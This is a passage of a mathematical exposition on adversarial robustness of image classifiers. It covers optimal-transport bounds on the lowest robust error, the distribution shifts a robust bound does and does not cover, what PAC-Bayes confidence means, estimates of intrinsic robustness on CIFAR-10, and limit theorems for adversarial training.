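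A bound of $b=0.10$ therefore implies $T\ge0.80$. However we pair the two classes, at least 80% of the pairs are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

For example, let inputs be uniform on the interval from $-1$ to 1, let the label be the sign of the input, and take $\varepsilon=0.1$. Pairing each $x$ between $-0.2$ and 0 with $x+0.2$ puts 20% of the pairs within reach. No pairing can put more within reach, because the other negative inputs are too far from any positive one. So $T=0.80$ and $R^*=0.10$. The classifier that splits the interval at 0 attains $R^*$, since the adversary can push only the 10% of inputs between $-0.1$ and 0.1 across the boundary.

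That classifier is the true rule, but its robust error is 0.10 because robust error compares the classifier's answer on the moved input with the label of the original input. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) contrasts this with a second definition, which uses the true label of the moved input. Under that definition, the true rule has no error. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) points out that robust error under our definition can be zero only if the classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

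A bound below 1 can still imply nothing about separation. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 0.5 under any attack, so only a bound below 0.5 restricts $D$. With ten equally common classes, the bound must be below 0.9.

The threshold is lower when the classes are unequal in size. If one class makes up a tenth of $D$, always predicting the other class gives a robust error of 0.10, so a bound of 0.10 implies nothing about overlap. Pydi and Jog extend the formula to this case by allowing each rare example to be paired with any example in the larger class. If the rare class has share $s$, this gives $R^*=s(1-T)$. With $s=0.1$, a bound of 0.04 gives $T\ge0.6$, so at least 60% of the rare examples have a partner more than $2\varepsilon$ away under every pairing.

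For more than two classes, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) replaces pairs with larger groups of examples whose balls share a point. A linear program gives the lowest possible error on a dataset, though the full program can be too large to solve.

A vacuous bound supports no conclusion about the data distribution. The bound of about $6\times10^{10}$ for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 would hold whether the classes were perfectly separable or no classifier could beat guessing. Even a measured robust error of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 wouldn't show that the classes overlap, because another network might have a much lower robust error on the same distribution.

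### Which shifted distributions a robust bound covers

Robust error is also an ordinary error, measured on the worst of many distributions. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest $r$ for which we can turn one into the other by moving every input at most $r$. Here we also require each input to keep its label. With $W_\infty$ for this distance,

$$R(h)=\max_{D':\,W_\infty(D,D')\le\varepsilon}\ \Pr_{(x',y)\sim D'}\big[h(x')\neq y\big].$$

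To prove this, let $D'$ be any distribution in the ball. Each of its inputs was moved from some $x$ at most $\varepsilon$ away, and if $h$ errs on the moved input, $h$ has a robust error at $x$. The ordinary error on $D'$ is therefore at most the robust error on $D$. For the other direction, we move every input that has a misclassified point within $\varepsilon$ to such a point and leave the rest unchanged. The ordinary error on the resulting distribution equals the robust error on $D$.

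The second half needs care because the misclassified points we choose must define a proper distribution. Pydi and Jog show that this is possible if the inputs to which the classifier gives each answer form a Borel set, the standard kind of set in probability theory. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this condition. The inputs within $\varepsilon$ of a Borel set don't always form a Borel set, so Pydi and Jog first extend the probabilities to a slightly larger family of sets. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the same equality for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) connects this equality to adversarial training, which minimises the largest average loss over all distributions within $\varepsilon$ of the training sample.

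So if the robust error on $D$ is at most $b$, the network's ordinary error is at most $b$ on every distribution in the ball. Suppose a new camera raises every colour value by 5 on the 0 to 255 scale. A bound for the maximum norm with $\varepsilon=8/255$ covers the new photographs, even if none of them could have come from the old camera. If the new camera raised every value by 20, the distribution of its photographs would be outside the ball.

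The ball is narrower than those in much other work on shifted distributions, which limit the average distance that inputs move, not the largest. If 1% of the inputs move by $100\varepsilon$ and the rest don't move, the average distance is $\varepsilon$, but a robust bound at radius $\varepsilon$ doesn't cover the resulting distribution.

Pydi and Jog prove that, for two classes, the best classifier for the hardest distribution in the ball has an ordinary error of exactly $R^*$. In the interval example, the adversary moves the negative inputs between $-0.2$ and 0 up by 0.1, and the positive inputs between 0 and 0.2 down by 0.1. Both groups are then spread evenly from $-0.1$ to 0.1. No classifier can do better than guess on these inputs, which make up 20% of the data, so the error is at least 0.10. A bound $b$ on one network therefore implies that no shift within $\varepsilon$ can push the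 best achievable error above $b$.

### Groups and shifts outside the guarantee

Because robust error is an average over $D$, a bound of $b$ on it still allows a group of inputs that makes up a share $s$ of $D$ to have a robust error as high as $b/s$, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives this limit for $b = 0.05$.

| Group's share of $D$ | Highest possible robust error in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 |
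| 20% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1 |

A 5% certificate thus doesn't rule out total failure on a group that makes up 5% of the data, such as photographs taken at night. If we name the group in advance, we can compute a separate bound from its own examples, but the smaller sample makes that bound looser. Suppose we have 15,000 images, a KL term of 500 and $\delta=0.05$, and the random networks make no errors on the images. The kl form then gives an upper bound of 0.033 on the error for the whole distribution. For a group with 750 of those images, the same KL term gives a bound of 0.49.

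An upper bound on robust error at radius $\varepsilon$ also doesn't limit the error at larger radii. If every input is classified correctly and lies $1.5\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary, the robust error is 0 at radius $\varepsilon$ and 1 at radius $2\varepsilon$.

Changed labels and new kinds of input also fall outside the ball, even when the change looks small. For example, a hospital might revise its definition of a disease and relabel some old scans, or a classifier of handwritten digits might start to receive letters. We can use the total-variation distance for these cases instead. If the new distribution is at distance $\tau$ from $D$, the probability of any event differs by at most $\tau$ between the two, so the robust error on the new distribution is at most $b+\tau$.

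The increase can be as large as $\tau$. Suppose the robust error is 0.10 and the hospital relabels 3% of its scans, all of which the classifier used to get right under every permitted perturbation. The error rises to 0.13. We can't tell from the training sample how large $\tau$ will be, so we need information about the new setting.

The two distances measure different changes. The brighter camera may shift $D$ by a total-variation distance of 1, which makes $b+\tau$ useless, but the robust bound still covers this shift. Relabelling 3% of the scans shifts $D$ by a total-variation distance of only 0.03, but moving the inputs cannot reproduce this change.

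### What the confidence parameter means

The probability $1-\delta$ in a PAC-Bayesian bound is over samples from a fixed $D$. Once we have drawn the sample and trained the network, the inequality either holds or fails, and how strongly we should believe that it holds depends on which distributions were plausible beforehand. A bound of 0.10 with $\delta=0.05$ therefore doesn't by itself justify being 95% sure that the robust error on $D$ is at most 0.10.

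A small example shows how far apart these two probabilities can be. Suppose we test one classifier, fixed in advance, on 29 examples. If it makes no robust errors, the exact binomial upper limit on its true robust error at $\delta=0.05$ is 0.098. Now suppose we repeat this test with 1,000 different data sources. The classifier's true robust error is 0.12 on 990 of them and 0.02 on the other ten.

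On a source with error 0.12, the classifier passes all 29 tests with probability $0.88^{29}\approx0.025$, so about 24 of the 990 such sources get a false ceiling of 0.098. On a source with error 0.02, the probability is $0.98^{29}\approx0.56$, so five or six of the ten such sources get the same ceiling, which is true for them. About 80% of the sources that get this ceiling therefore have an error above it, even though the method fails on fewer than 5% of samples from any single source.

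To get a degree of belief about $D$, we would have to assign probabilities to the possible data distributions before seeing the data. The PAC-Bayes prior $P$ doesn't provide these probabilities, because it is a distribution over classifiers.

With a large sample, lowering $\delta$ to one in a million barely raises the bound. We would then expect at most 0.001 false ceilings across 1,000 sources, whatever the mix of sources. This relies on the examples being independent draws from $D$, and in practice I would worry much more about that assumption than about $\delta$.

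### Estimating the lowest possible robust error

A PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on $R^*$, but we also need a lower limit to find out whether a better classifier could exist. Bhagoji and colleagues computed one for each of three image datasets, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes. They paired images from different classes whenever the two were at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, then found the largest set of these pairs in which no image appears twice. The formula then gives the lowest robust error possible on the sample, $\hat R^*$.

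For Euclidean perturbations, adversarially trained networks did worse than $\hat R^*$, and the difference grew with the radius, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at radii above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. For maximum-norm perturbations, $\hat R^*$ was zero over most of the range. On the CIFAR-10 pair, it stayed at zero up to a radius of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.

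Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, note that Bhagoji and colleagues don't relate the transport cost of the sample to that of $D$. One direction is easy, though. The best classifier for $D$ doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. At $\delta=0.05$, its robust error on 4,000 images exceeds $R^*$ by at most 0.019. The best classifier for the sample does at least as well there, and so

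$$R^*\ge\hat R^*-0.019.$$

Like a PAC-Bayes bound, this holds for every $D$. If $\hat R^*$ were 0.06 and a PAC-Bayes bound gave 0.10, we could place $R^*$ between about 0.04 and 0.10.

But $\hat R^*$ can also be zero when the classes in $D$ are not separable. Suppose a coin toss decides each label, and the sampled images are so far apart that their balls don't overlap. Then $\hat R^*$ is zero, but no classifier can have an error below 0.5 on new data. The zeros for the maximum norm are therefore weak evidence that the classes in $D$ are separable.

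Mahloujifar and colleagues instead use a property called concentration of measure. They judge a moved input by its own true label, which gives the same robust error as our definition if small perturbations never change the true label. They also assume that the classifier has an ordinary error of at least $\alpha$, so the region where it errs has probability at least $\alpha$. The adversary succeeds on every input within $\varepsilon$ of that region. The lowest possible robust error is therefore the smallest probability that such an enlarged region can have. If $D$ is highly concentrated, even a small region comes close to almost every input, so no classifier with that much ordinary error can be robust.

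We can't search all regions, so Mahloujifar and colleagues search a limited family. For the maximum norm, they cover dense clusters of images with boxes and treat everything outside them as the error region. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, the best region they found held 5.9% of the test images before it was enlarged by $\varepsilon$ and 18.1% after. When they required an ordinary error of about 13%, to match an adversarially trained network from 2018, the enlarged region held 29% of the images. The network's robust error under attack was 53%, so concentration can't account for all of its errors.

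*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) found that even these estimates were too high. It replaced the boxes with a single flat boundary. For Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=1$, theory gives an exact value of 26.0%. The flat boundary gave 26.4%, while the boxes gave 89.8%. On CIFAR-10, the best region behind a flat boundary grew only from 5.2% to 6.3%.

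Prescott and colleagues separate three sources of error in such estimates. The family may leave out the best region, the sample may misrepresent $D$, and the search may miss the best region in the family. The first and third can only make the estimate too high, so a large value may just reflect a poor search.

A very low value may be unattainable if real classifiers cannot make their errors in the region that gives it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) shows this for two Gaussian classes, where the best error region lies far from the boundary between the classes and any sensible classifier is right. Zhang and Evans therefore look only at regions where people disagree about the labels. They define an image's label uncertainty as one minus the share of people who chose the assigned label, plus the largest share for any other label. If 70% of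 people see a cat and 25% a dog, an image labelled "cat" scores 0.55. On CIFAR-10, the errors of leading robust networks had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average over all images was below 0.1.

The table compares the estimates for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

| Method | Ordinary error assumed | Estimated lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 5% | 18% |
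| Flat boundary (Prescott and colleagues) | 5% | 6% |
| No label condition (Zhang and Evans) | 8% | 10% |
| Label uncertainty of at least 0.17 (Zhang and Evans) | 8% | 18% |

The best network in the 2021 comparison had a robust error of 34% and an ordinary error of about 8%. Zhang and Evans treat the 18% in the last row as a limit for such networks, but I don't think it is firm. Their method uses a heuristic to search a limited family of regions, and Prescott and colleagues had already shown how much a better search can lower the estimate. A network with a lower ordinary error, or with errors on less ambiguous images, could also have a robust error below 18% without contradicting the estimate.

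### Central limit theorems for adversarial training

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how close the best error on a sample is to the best error on $D$. Their adversary may move an input any distance but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance, such as $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. As $p$ grows, this adversary approaches the usual one, which has a hard limit on distance.

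They exclude the hard limit because it can make the lowest error $R^*$ jump. Suppose three equally common classes lie at the points $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, distance is the sum of the changes in the two coordinates, and $\varepsilon=1$. The adversary can move all three points to the origin, so every classifier errs at least two thirds of the time. If the third point shifts left by any amount, however small, the adversary can no longer bring it to the same place as either of the others, and $R^*$ drops to one third.

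From here on, let $R^*$ and $\hat R^*$ be the lowest errors against the softer adversary, on $D$ and on a sample of $m$ examples. Kim and Kwon's first theorem states that

$$\sqrt m\,\big(\hat R^*-\mathbb{E}[\hat R^*]\big)$$

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Its variance depends on how much the contribution to the optimum differs between examples. The theorem requires a unique solution to the dual of the transport problem, which Kim and Kwon prove for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, apart from a degenerate case.

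The theorem describes how $\hat R^*$ varies around its average, which may differ from $R^*$. Replacing one example changes $\hat R^*$ by at most $1/m$, so with 50,000 examples its standard deviation is at most 0.0022. The estimate would hardly change from one sample to the next, but it could be consistently too low by a much larger amount.

The second theorem compares the lowest error on the sample directly with the lowest error on $D$, after adding random noise with a smooth density to the inputs of both. The scaled difference again approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. This removes the bias, but the result applies to a blurred version of $D$. Both theorems hold only in the limit of large samples, and the variances of the limiting distributions depend on $D$, so neither theorem gives a distribution-free guarantee for a particular sample.

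Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the best classifier for the sample performs on $D$ than the best classifier for $D$. For inputs with $n\ge3$ coordinates that aren't too spread out, the expected excess is at most a constant times $m^{-1/n}$. CIFAR-10 images have 3072 coordinates, so halving this bound would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data. If the images occupy a set of much lower dimension, the rate depends on that dimension instead, but even at a rate of $m^{-1/20}$, halving the bound would take about a million times as much data. The rate is this slow because the classifier can be any function. A PAC-Bayes bound doesn't depend on the input's dimension in this way, because its penalty term depends only on the distance between the posterior and the prior.
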